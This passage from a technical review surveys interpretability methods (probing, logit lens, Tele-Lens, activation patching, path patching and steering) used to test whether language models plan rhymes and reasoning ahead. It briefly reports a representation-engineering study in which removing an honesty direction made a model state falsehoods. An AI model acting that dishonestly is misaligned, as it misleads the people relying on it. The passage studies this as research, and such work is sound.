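The probes beat chance on all six in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and usually did worse on the untuned versions. They still beat chance when trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as two different sets of maths problems. Accuracy levelled off at between 8 and 32 hidden units, so small probes were enough. The probes also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

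A probe can predict features of a response without detecting a plan, so Dong and colleagues are too quick to conclude that a model plans its response whenever a probe makes "non-trivial predictions" about it. A probe could predict whether an answer will be correct by detecting that the question is hard. A request for a detailed guide leads to a long answer whether or not the model has planned the length. The experiment compared the probes with chance, so it doesn't show how much could have been predicted from the prompt alone. In Hanna and Ameisen's patching test, which used the same animal task, swapping the activations at the end of the prompt usually left the animal unchanged. Dong and colleagues name the causal role of these representations as the main open question.

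The researchers also found that probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpreted this as the model outlining the response, attending to local details and then returning to the outline. However, they had trained the probes on the prompt and applied them to later positions, so the dip could instead mean that the information had moved to directions these probes didn't detect.

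In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph itself from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a paragraph break. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to the vectors of a text autoencoder, which compresses text into a vector and turns the vector back into text.

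The baseline gave the blank model the first few tokens of the real paragraph. On a similarity scale where a blank prompt scored 0.20 and the full context scored 0.82, the inserted activations scored 0.43, the linear map 0.55, and five real tokens 0.50. The activations therefore helped about as much as seeing the paragraph's first five tokens. The linear map's paragraphs were in a related field or closer 76% of the time, but they matched moderately specific details only 3% of the time.

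Results were weaker for text further ahead. From the end of the prompt, a similar map could often recover the subject of the whole text but few of its details. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between decoded text and the next paragraph's topic was only 0.12 before the paragraph break and rose to 0.48 at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about future text. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there, and that a plan may exist even if a probe fails to find it.

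### From the logit lens to Tele-Lens

A probe for ten rhyme families can't reveal an unexpected word. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, covers the whole vocabulary without any training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by $L$, the matrix that the model applies after its last layer to get token scores. Leaving out a rescaling step and writing vectors as rows,

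$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(hL)$$

If "night" already scores highest after layer 40 when the model has written "and hoped that dawn would end the", the model has probably chosen its next word by that layer. The lens is less useful at the line break, eight tokens earlier. The model uses $L$ to choose the next token, so a plan for a later word may lie in directions that have little effect on the output of $L$.

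A trained adapter can translate between the two. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built one called Tele-Lens (they are a different team from the one that measured the depth of latent reasoning). It computes

$$\tilde{h} = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{h}L)$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the activation to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and $B$ expands the result back to the activation's original length. The vector $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead to predict. Training changes $A$, $B$ and $e_\delta$ but not $L$. For Qwen3-32B, $A$ and $B$ together have about 2.6 million weights per layer, a tenth as many as an unrestricted square matrix. To predict the final answer, the team dropped $e_\delta$, and to predict the length of the reasoning, they replaced $L$ with a layer that outputs a single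 number.

The Tele-Lens study examined chains of thought on 12 datasets. Three required explicit step-by-step procedures, five involved maths or logic puzzles, and four relied mainly on knowledge and reading. Each dataset had up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems. The study used two models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the team trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning so that its reasoning would be short and regular. The team treated the 7B model as an upper bound on how much planning to expect.

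In the parity task, the model has to decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the sequence in writing. The table gives the average probability that Tele-Lens assigned to the final answer just after the model counted each digit:

| Position in the count | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third from last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
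| Second from last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A running count wouldn't have helped the adapter much before the end. In the two full examples the paper prints, the target digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14, so the last digit reverses the answer roughly half the time. But the last digit is in the prompt, so a model that looked one digit ahead could already have computed the answer. Tele-Lens found no sign of this. In another task, the model had to determine whether two points lie on the same loop of a graph, and again the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

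This is good evidence that the written steps help produce the answer. It is weaker evidence that models in general plan only a short way ahead. A model can't plan towards an answer it can't work out internally, and without a chain of thought Qwen3-32B was right on only 46.8% of parity problems, no better than chance.

On easier tasks, such as questions about common sense and general knowledge, Tele-Lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues call this a rough "gist", because on almost every task these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought. The lower accuracy fits an early guess better than a finished plan, though the adapter may also have missed some of the information in the activations.

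The early signal was still useful for deciding when Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought. When the signal's confidence had to pass a strict threshold, the model skipped its chain of thought on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

The adapter's accuracy in predicting the reasoning itself fell quickly for tokens further ahead. In the 7B model, its top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Accuracy declined more slowly only on tasks such as parity, where the written steps follow a fixed pattern. Qwen3-32B's reasoning was much harder to predict.

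A probe that predicts reasoning length may be using cues from the prompt rather than a plan for the whole solution. Tele-Lens predicted reasoning length well for the 7B model on parity, where longer sequences take longer to count and the sequence's length is in the prompt. On the loop task, reasoning length depends on the distance between the two points, which isn't obvious from the prompt, and the predictions were poor. Prompt cues could also explain some of Dong and colleagues' results in predicting response lengths and reasoning steps.

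### Measuring the horizon in story events

Jung and colleagues predicted what kind of event would come next in a story, since a story has no final answer to predict. They had four models write 500 stories each and used GPT-6 Sol to find 23,355 events in the 2,000 stories. Each event had at least one of three labels: change within a character, between characters, or in the story's world. Events were about 344 characters of text apart, so even the next event was usually much further away than the rhyme in a couplet.

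At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the three labels for the next event, the one after it, and so on. For each model, the researchers used 300 stories for training, 100 for choosing the layer and penalty, and 100 for testing, without splitting any story between sets. Every story had equal weight, however many events it contained.

The text-only predictors received the same text that the model had processed at that point. One used an embedding of the whole text, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts. The scores below are average precision for predicting the next event. A perfect predictor scores 1, and the frequency baseline, which uses only label frequencies, scores the frequency of the label. The last column shows how many events ahead the probe significantly beat this baseline.

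| Model | Frequencies only | Better text-only predictor | Probe on activations | Events ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 1 to 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 1 to 7, and 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 1 to 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 1 to 4, and 6 |

Gemma's horizon would be nine events if the baseline were frequencies, but it shrinks to one event, as in every other model, when the baseline is the text-only predictors. From three to eleven events ahead, Gemma's probe scored slightly below the better text-only predictor. Jung and colleagues suggest that unresolved conflicts and relationships make some kinds of event more likely without determining which will happen. For instance, if two characters have quarrelled, a reader can expect something to change between them before long, and an embedding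 model can predict this too.

The probe's advantage in predicting the next event is more interesting, but it depends on how good the text-only predictors are. In three of the four models, an embedding of just the last three sentences did better than both of the main text-only predictors. The probe still did better than that embedding, by 0.034 in Qwen and by 0.066 to 0.079 in the other two.

The researchers then tried steering with the probe's direction for events that change a relationship, adding it to the activations at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. In OLMo, at a strength of 16 times the normal variation along that direction, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by 24 points. Stories averaged 3.6 of these events without steering, 4.6 with the direction added and 1.4 with it subtracted. A random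 direction of the same size also lowered the share, but only by about 7 points.

Steering didn't work in Gemma, although Gemma's probe predicted these events about as well as OLMo's (0.673 against 0.679). At half that strength, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the share, and most of the stories became incoherent. At full strength, all of them did. Being able to read something along a direction evidently doesn't guarantee that steering along it will have the intended effect.

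Even in OLMo, the result does not show that the model had a plan. The researchers steered throughout the story, and adding the direction also made the other two kinds of change less common. The steering may have altered the general character of the story without affecting any choice about a particular event.

### Measuring shared information with compressed codes

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu, Baris Askin and colleagues compressed activations with autoencoders to avoid the risk that a probe solves the task itself. One autoencoder reduced all the activations from a prompt, except those in the last layer, to one of 256 codes. They trained it only to reconstruct the activations from that code. A separate autoencoder reduced the last-layer activation used to predict each later token to one of 64 codes.

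The team then counted how often each prompt code $a$ occurred with each later code $b$ and calculated their mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This value is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one code becomes more predictive of the other. The researchers compared values only within a task, because the absolute values depend on the number of codes.

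They studied small models they had trained themselves. On sentences from an artificial grammar, mutual information dropped to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. A model more than twice the size showed the same rapid decline. Ordinary probes on this model clearly beat guessing only for the next token.

In the path-finding task, the model received a shuffled list of links and had to find a route from node 1 to node 2. When the route had two intermediate nodes, the prompt code contained more information about the second than the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. When the route had four, the amount of information stayed comparatively high along the route instead of fading with distance.

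The team also used this task to test for alternatives. Each graph contained two correct routes and at least one decoy that started at node 1 but never reached node 2, and the routes shared no nodes in between. On problems the model had solved, the team compared how much information the prompt code contained about the unused correct route and about a decoy. On short routes, it contained 7.6 times as much about the unused correct route. On long routes, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85% of the long routes and had a ratio of 1.82.

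Copying the prompt can't easily explain these ratios, since the decoy is in the prompt too. But a network that traces links back from the goal would reach both correct routes and miss the decoy, so it could encode the alternative without comparing it with the route it chose. Low values are also hard to interpret, because the autoencoder could lose much of any plan. On short routes, it compressed an average of 591,360 numbers into one of 256 codes, which can carry at most 8 bits.

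### When a probe reads something the model never uses

Neither mutual information nor probe accuracy shows whether the model uses the information. In a toy model, for example, the first line ends in "fright" or "fear", and the second ends in "night" or "appear". At the last word of the first line, the model stores a number $q$, which is $+1$ for "fright" and $-1$ for "fear". An attention head copies $q$ to the line break as $r$.

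When the model reaches the end of the second line, it looks back at the last word of the first line and ignores the copy:

$$P(\text{night}) = \sigma(4q + 0 \cdot r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An experimenter who trains a probe at the line break might get $P(\text{night}) = \sigma(3r)$. This probe favours the right word in every ordinary couplet, several tokens before the model writes it. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the experimenter changes one of the numbers after the head has made its copy:

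| Run | $q$ at the last word | $r$ at the line break | Probe's probability of "night" | Model's probability of "night" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line ends in "fright" | +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Line ends in "fear" | −1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Fright", with $r$ changed | +1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| "Fright", with $q$ changed | −1 | +1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Changing $r$ reverses the probe's prediction but has no effect on the poem, while changing $q$ reverses the rhyme but does not change the probe's prediction. The two numbers always agree in ordinary text, so no amount of additional ordinary text would reveal the difference.

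Real models can behave this way too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* cites earlier studies in which probes recovered features that a model did not use for its task. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance whether the weight on $r$ is 0 or 4, and the probe would be just as accurate either way. To find out, they have to change the activation at the line break and see whether the rhyme changes.

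## Swapping activations between runs: activation patching

Activation patching makes this kind of change by copying an activation from one run of a model into another. It needs no training data, and the experimenter doesn't have to know which direction in the activation represents the rhyme, because the whole activation is copied.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic steps. For the couplet about fright, they would be:

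1. Choose a matched pair of prompts. Ma and Rui used the line ending in "fright" and the version ending in "fear".
2. Run the model on the source prompt, here the one with "fear", and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, the one with "fright", and record how it ends the second line.
4. Run the base prompt again. When the computation reaches a chosen layer and position, replace the activation there with the saved one, then let the model carry on as usual.
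5. Have the model write the second line, and measure how far the ending has shifted towards the source prompt's rhyme.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and position of interest, then for other pairs of prompts.

At layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the replacement is

$$h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,i} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,i}$$

Patching the line break leaves the activations at earlier positions unchanged. Attention heads can still read "fright" from its own position, so the rhyme will change only if the copied activation has more influence than that word.

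To compare patches, the experimenter chooses a score $m$ and divides the shift that the patch causes by the full difference between the two runs:

$$E_{\ell,i} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the output, and an effect of 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source run's behaviour.

For example, Maar and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B complete a couplet that began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". After "And stood for years, enduring", the model favoured "every trick". When they steered it towards rhymes with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain". Their score was the logit of "sun" minus the logit of "every" (logits are the token scores that go into the softmax). It was −2.6 in the base run and 5.48 in the steered run, which served as the source. Copying the outputs of just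 two attention heads from the steered run raised the score to 4.61:

$$E = \frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

The values for three other couplets were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.93. The choice between "every" and "sun" comes before the rhyme, so the two heads evidently help the model pick words that lead to it. The heads contributed much only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the line.

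### Choosing the two prompts

A patch carries over everything that differs between the two activations, so the prompts should differ only in the property under study. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, explains that when a couplet prompt ends at the line break, the activation there holds the state from which the model continues the whole poem. A patch from an unrelated poem might therefore change the rhyme only because it carries over that poem's context. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens so their positions line up.

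The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A source prompt about the Louvre helps find where the model handles the landmark, while an Italian translation helps find where it represents the language. Similarly, changing "fright" to "fear" changes both the word and the rhyme. Comparing this with a source line ending in "spite", which keeps the rhyme, would help separate the two effects.

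In early work, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used noise instead of a second prompt, a method that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* calls causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and restored one original activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the name's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

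In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiments with a second landmark in place of the noise. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the second landmark.

Zhang and Nanda looked for an explanation in a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers still use the task, partly because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Wang and colleagues had traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, including "name movers" that attend to the right name and copy it. Name movers normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention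 on the right name. After Zhang and Nanda added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Swapping the names instead kept the heads' usual pattern, with the two names' roles reversed.

Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever possible. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

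### Patching an effect in or out

In many tasks, one of the two prompts produces the behaviour being studied and the other doesn't. Copying an activation from the first run into the second tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the second run into the first tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that they can give different results.

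Suppose a model produces a rhyme if either of two heads supplies it. Patching the rhyme into either head makes the model produce it, but patching it out of one head has no effect because the other still supplies it. If the model needs both heads, patching the rhyme into only one has no effect, and patching it out of either removes the rhyme.

Real models have such backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers they had found, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Backups make an unchanged output hard to interpret, since the model might have encoded the relevant information either outside the patched location or in both places. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was encoded elsewhere.

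With "fright" and "fear", both prompts produce a rhyme, so a single patch introduces one rhyme and removes part of the support for the other. It helps to count the lines that rhyme with "fear" separately from those that still rhyme with "fright". A patch that lowers the "fright" count without raising the "fear" count may have only removed the old rhyme, or it may have damaged the model.

### What to replace and how to score the result

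Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to individual heads and MLPs. Replacing the residual stream overwrites everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so it is good for finding which layers and positions to examine, but it can't show which component put the information there.

Patching several layers at once can reveal an effect that no single layer has, but it can also exaggerate how localised the effect is. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, patching a window of adjacent MLPs typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching each MLP separately. They advise starting with single layers and treating the result for a window as the joint effect of its layers.

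Both guides favour the logit difference as the score. A component that adds a vector to the residual stream usually changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the starting point, which is not true of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probabilities can also hide components that reduce support for the right answer, because a probability already near zero can't fall much further. However, the logit difference can make indiscriminate damage to the model look like a shift towards the source, because the damage may lower the base answer's logit. It therefore helps to check each logit separately.

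Logit differences are harder to use when the target is several tokens away. An experimenter could fix the words in between, such as "and hoped that dawn would end the", and compare "night" with a word that rhymes with "fear", but these words already make "night" more likely. Sampling whole lines measures the behaviour of interest directly and allows the model to reach the rhyme through different words. But it can miss partial effects, since a patch may make "appear" much more likely without making it likely enough to turn up in the samples. The estimates are also noisy: if the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 lines has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

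Sampling takes a lot of computation, too. A sweep over Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers at two positions, with five pairs of prompts and 20 lines each, requires 12,400 completions. Attribution patching is a much cheaper approximation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects across a model. For an activation $a$ and a score $M$, the estimate is

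$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction for curvature and a reliability score that flags components where the correction is large relative to the estimate. Because attribution patching uses gradients, it works with a logit difference but not directly with a count of sampled rhymes.

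### A rhyme that many models store and few use

Ma and Rui applied both probing and patching to couplets. For the probes, they took 1,200 couplets that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, removed the second lines and had each model write new ones. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the resulting couplets to predict the model's rhyme word, and tested the probes on the other 200.

On average, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. Probes at the line break of a couplet did far better. They also did better than probes at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, their accuracy advantage over probes at the first word grew from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was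 indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion weights but clear in the largest ones.

The rhyme is therefore readable at the line break in the largest model of each family, though the copy there might go unused.

Ma and Rui tested this by patching the whole residual stream with five pairs of prompts. The pairs ended in "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". For each layer and position, they sampled 20 second lines per pair and counted how many rhymed with the source prompt's word. The table gives the share of lines that did so when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position:

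| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B substantially used the rhyme at the line break. None of the other 13 models scored above 7% there, and two smaller models from the Gemma-3 family, with 4 and 12 billion weights, scored zero. Patching the last word helps check these negative results. In Qwen3-32B, this usually redirected the rhyme, so the method could detect an effect in that model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it worked only 1% of the time, so the low score at the line break is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the rhyme there.

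When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the effect of patching the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Patching the last word worked well in the early layers. Around layer 30 it became much less effective and patching the line break began to work, a crossover they call a handoff.

Both prompts in each listed pair also include the same opening words for the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment doesn't show whether the representation at the line break affects how that line begins.

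### Why the influence moves near layer 30

The toy model with two copies of the rhyme can reproduce this crossover. As before, $q$ is the rhyme at the last word and $r$ is the copy that an attention head makes at the line break, but this time later tokens can use either one:

$$\text{logit}(\text{night}) - \text{logit}(\text{appear}) = aq + br$$

The effect of a patch depends on the weights $a$ and $b$ and on whether the patch comes before or after the layer where the head makes its copy. The table shows the normalised effects:

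| What later tokens use | Last word, before the copy | Last word, after the copy | Line break, before the copy | Line break, after the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the last word ($b=0$) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the line break ($a=0$) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equally ($a=b$) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the head copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break, patching the last word always works, because the head then copies the new rhyme. Patching the line break at this stage never works, because the head later copies "fright" there. After the copy, each patch changes only one of the two numbers, so their effects show which one the later tokens use.

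Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B look like the first row. Gemma-3-27B looks most like the second, though it may be closer to a mixture of the second and third. Maar and colleagues suggest that in Gemma-3-27B some information flows from the last word to the second line without passing through the line break.

The crossover shows where the model gets its rhyme, but not how specific the information is. The line break might hold a chosen word such as "appear", a set of candidates, or just the sound of "fear". All three would produce the same crossover, since Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with the source. Copying the sound to a more convenient place would be a much weaker kind of preparation than choosing a word.

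### Following one route through the network

Path patching can show how information about the rhyme reached the line break, which patching the residual stream there doesn't show. It changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths through a network.

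They illustrate the idea with a two-layer network, in which each layer adds its output to its input:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each appearance its own label separates the routes:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Ordinary patching of the first layer's output changes both $x_3$ and $x_1$. Path patching can isolate the route through both layers by setting $x_3$ to the source input and leaving the other three at the base input.

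Ma and Rui wanted to isolate the route from the last word, through particular heads, to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They first patched heads one at a time between layers 27 and 45, but none had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and patched the top few together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, while patching the top five redirected 46% of the lines. The top three may still have shifted the logits without changing the sampled word.

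However, this test used head outputs from the complete source run, so they could include information that had reached the line break in other ways. Two-stage path patching is stricter:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activation replaced by the one from "fear". Save what each chosen head writes at the line break.
2. Run the "fright" prompt again with nothing changed at the last word. At the line break, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the saved ones.

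In the second run, the only information about "fear" is what those heads read from the last word. Patching the same five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, produced the source rhyme in 57% of lines. This is about 90% of the 63% rate that Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Adding more heads didn't help, and with 15 heads the rate fell to 32%. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did patching a comparison set of heads selected using the comma. Patching MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect, which suggests that attention carries the rhyme there.

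The 90% figure means that the five heads are nearly enough to bring about the change, but not that they account for 90% of how the model normally rhymes. One could test that by patching every other route and checking whether the original rhyme survives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues based their measure, the proportion explained, on this kind of test. A plausible set of routes can leave out much of the mechanism. When they tested a standard account of how a small two-layer model continues a phrase it has seen before, its routes explained only 28% of the effect of the heads involved, and a version with additional routes explained 49%.

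### Controls and sample size

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (removing a component's contribution), path patching, fresh sets of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states. Ma and Rui ran two controls at the last word, replacing the activation with zeros in one and with an activation from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds in the other. Both controls produced the source rhyme close to 0% of the time at every layer, and no 95% interval extended above 17%. The real fright/fear patch produced it up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and up to 90% in Qwen3-32B.

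These controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance at the last word would produce the new rhyme. Ma and Rui didn't run them at the line break, where the result is more surprising, but two other tests partly fill that gap. They patched the random heads at the line break, and in Gemma-3-27B they patched the comma between the last word and the line break, which had almost no effect.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers another check, from experiments on how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. The researchers measured how far each intervention moved an activation from its original value and compared that distance with the natural variation at the same position. Interventions at a key position and at the token after it moved the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the stated confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the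 result. The same comparison would work for the line break in a couplet.

The small number of prompts is a more serious limitation. Each rate comes from 100 lines spread over only five pairs, and lines from the same pair tend to behave alike. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another. Ma and Rui sensibly calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs, but five pairs can't represent the full variety of couplets. Layer 33 was also the best of 62 layers, so its 63% may be slightly too high. The 67% from patching every layer avoids this problem. For the five heads, the interval around the 90% figure extends past 100%.

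Ma and Rui checked this with steering on many more prompts and found the same pattern. They averaged activations over 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme sounds, then added the difference between two averages to the activations of new prompts. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering worked at the last word but not at the line break. The difference between the models is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of the five pairs.

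Jacopin ran a larger patching experiment on a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt was the first three lines of a poem, in two versions that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced the activations at the line break after that word, in every layer, with those from the other version, then had the model write the fourth line. The other version's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

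Jacopin's controls are also worth copying. Patching a prompt with its own activation left the output unchanged, as it should, and so did patching at a position before the two prompts diverged. An earlier version of the code failed the second test and turned out to contain an error. Using a source word that rhymed with the base word didn't significantly change how often the model kept its original rhyme.

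The patch had one clear effect on the text, which was that the fourth line opened with the source prompt's last word 33 times, compared with 4 times without the patch. The activation at the line break therefore contained information about that word, and the model could use this information to choose the next token, but patching the activation had no detectable effect on the rhyme about six words later.

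## Steering with directions: representation engineering

A patch copies everything stored at a position, which is how Jacopin's patch could carry over a word without changing the rhyme. Steering is meant to isolate one property by comparing many examples. If a hundred lines share a rhyme but differ in subject and wording, their activations should have mostly the rhyme in common, and an experimenter can add only that shared part to the model's activations on a new prompt.

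### Reading a direction and using it for control

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the general approach. Researchers look for directions in a model's activations that represent whole concepts, instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits, then use those directions to change the model's behaviour.

To find a direction for honesty, *Representation Engineering* gave chat models true statements along with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. It recorded the activations at each token of the statement under each instruction, subtracted one set from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. For most concepts, 5 to 128 examples were enough. The score of a new activation $h$ is its dot product with the direction, and these scores correctly indicated which instruction the model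 had received in over 90% of new examples.

Adding the direction to the activations made a model truthful even when the prompt told it to lie. Subtracting it made a truthful model claim that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction: whether it predicts the concept, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it impairs behaviour, and whether putting it back restores the behaviour. A probe provides only the first kind. In a test on the pleasantness of situations, logistic regression found the direction that classified them best, but steering along it had little or no effect. The difference between the two groups' average activations did best overall, and most steering experiments on planning use this method.

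A direction can also capture a related concept instead of the intended one. The honesty scores flagged a passage in which a model said it would tell the truth but added that lying might be tempting. Similarly, a direction for a rhyme could reflect the word the model has just read rather than the one it is about to choose.

### The difference of means

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be activations from lines that end in "-ick" and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ activations from lines that end in "-ain", all from the same layer and position. A steering vector $v$ has to work for every line, so it should bring the "-ick" activations as close as possible to the "-ain" activations on average:

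$$L(v) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert b_j - (a_i + v)\rVert^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = \bar b - \bar a$$

Anything that has the same average in both groups cancels out. The cancellation is imperfect with a limited number of lines, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of that number. Differences that correlate with the rhyme don't cancel, so if most of the "-ain" lines are about rain, the vector will also push the poem towards rain.

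Here is an example with three numbers per activation. The rhyme affects the first and third numbers, and the topic affects the second. (Real models rarely keep properties in separate entries like this.)

| Lines | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ending in "-ick" | (1, 5, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Ending in "-ain" | (4, 2, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | (3, 3, 4) |

The steering vector is $v = (3, 0, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the direction with length 1 is $d = v/5 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activation of a new line:

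$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Removing the direction takes away the part of $h$ that lies along $d$, measured from some centre $\mu$:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^\top d\big)\,d$$

Suppose the new line ends in "-ick" and has the activation $(1, 6, 0)$:

| Intervention | Result | Position along $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Add $v$ | (4, 6, 4) | 5.6 |
| Add $1.5v$ | (5.5, 6, 6) | 8.1 |
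| Patch in "-ain" example 1 | (4, 2, 4) | 5.6 |
| Remove $d$, with $\mu = 0$ | (0.64, 6, −0.48) | 0 |
| Remove $d$, with $\mu$ halfway between the averages | (2.14, 6, 1.52) | 2.5 |

Patching and adding $v$ move the line equally far towards "-ain", but the patch also changes the topic from 6 to 2.

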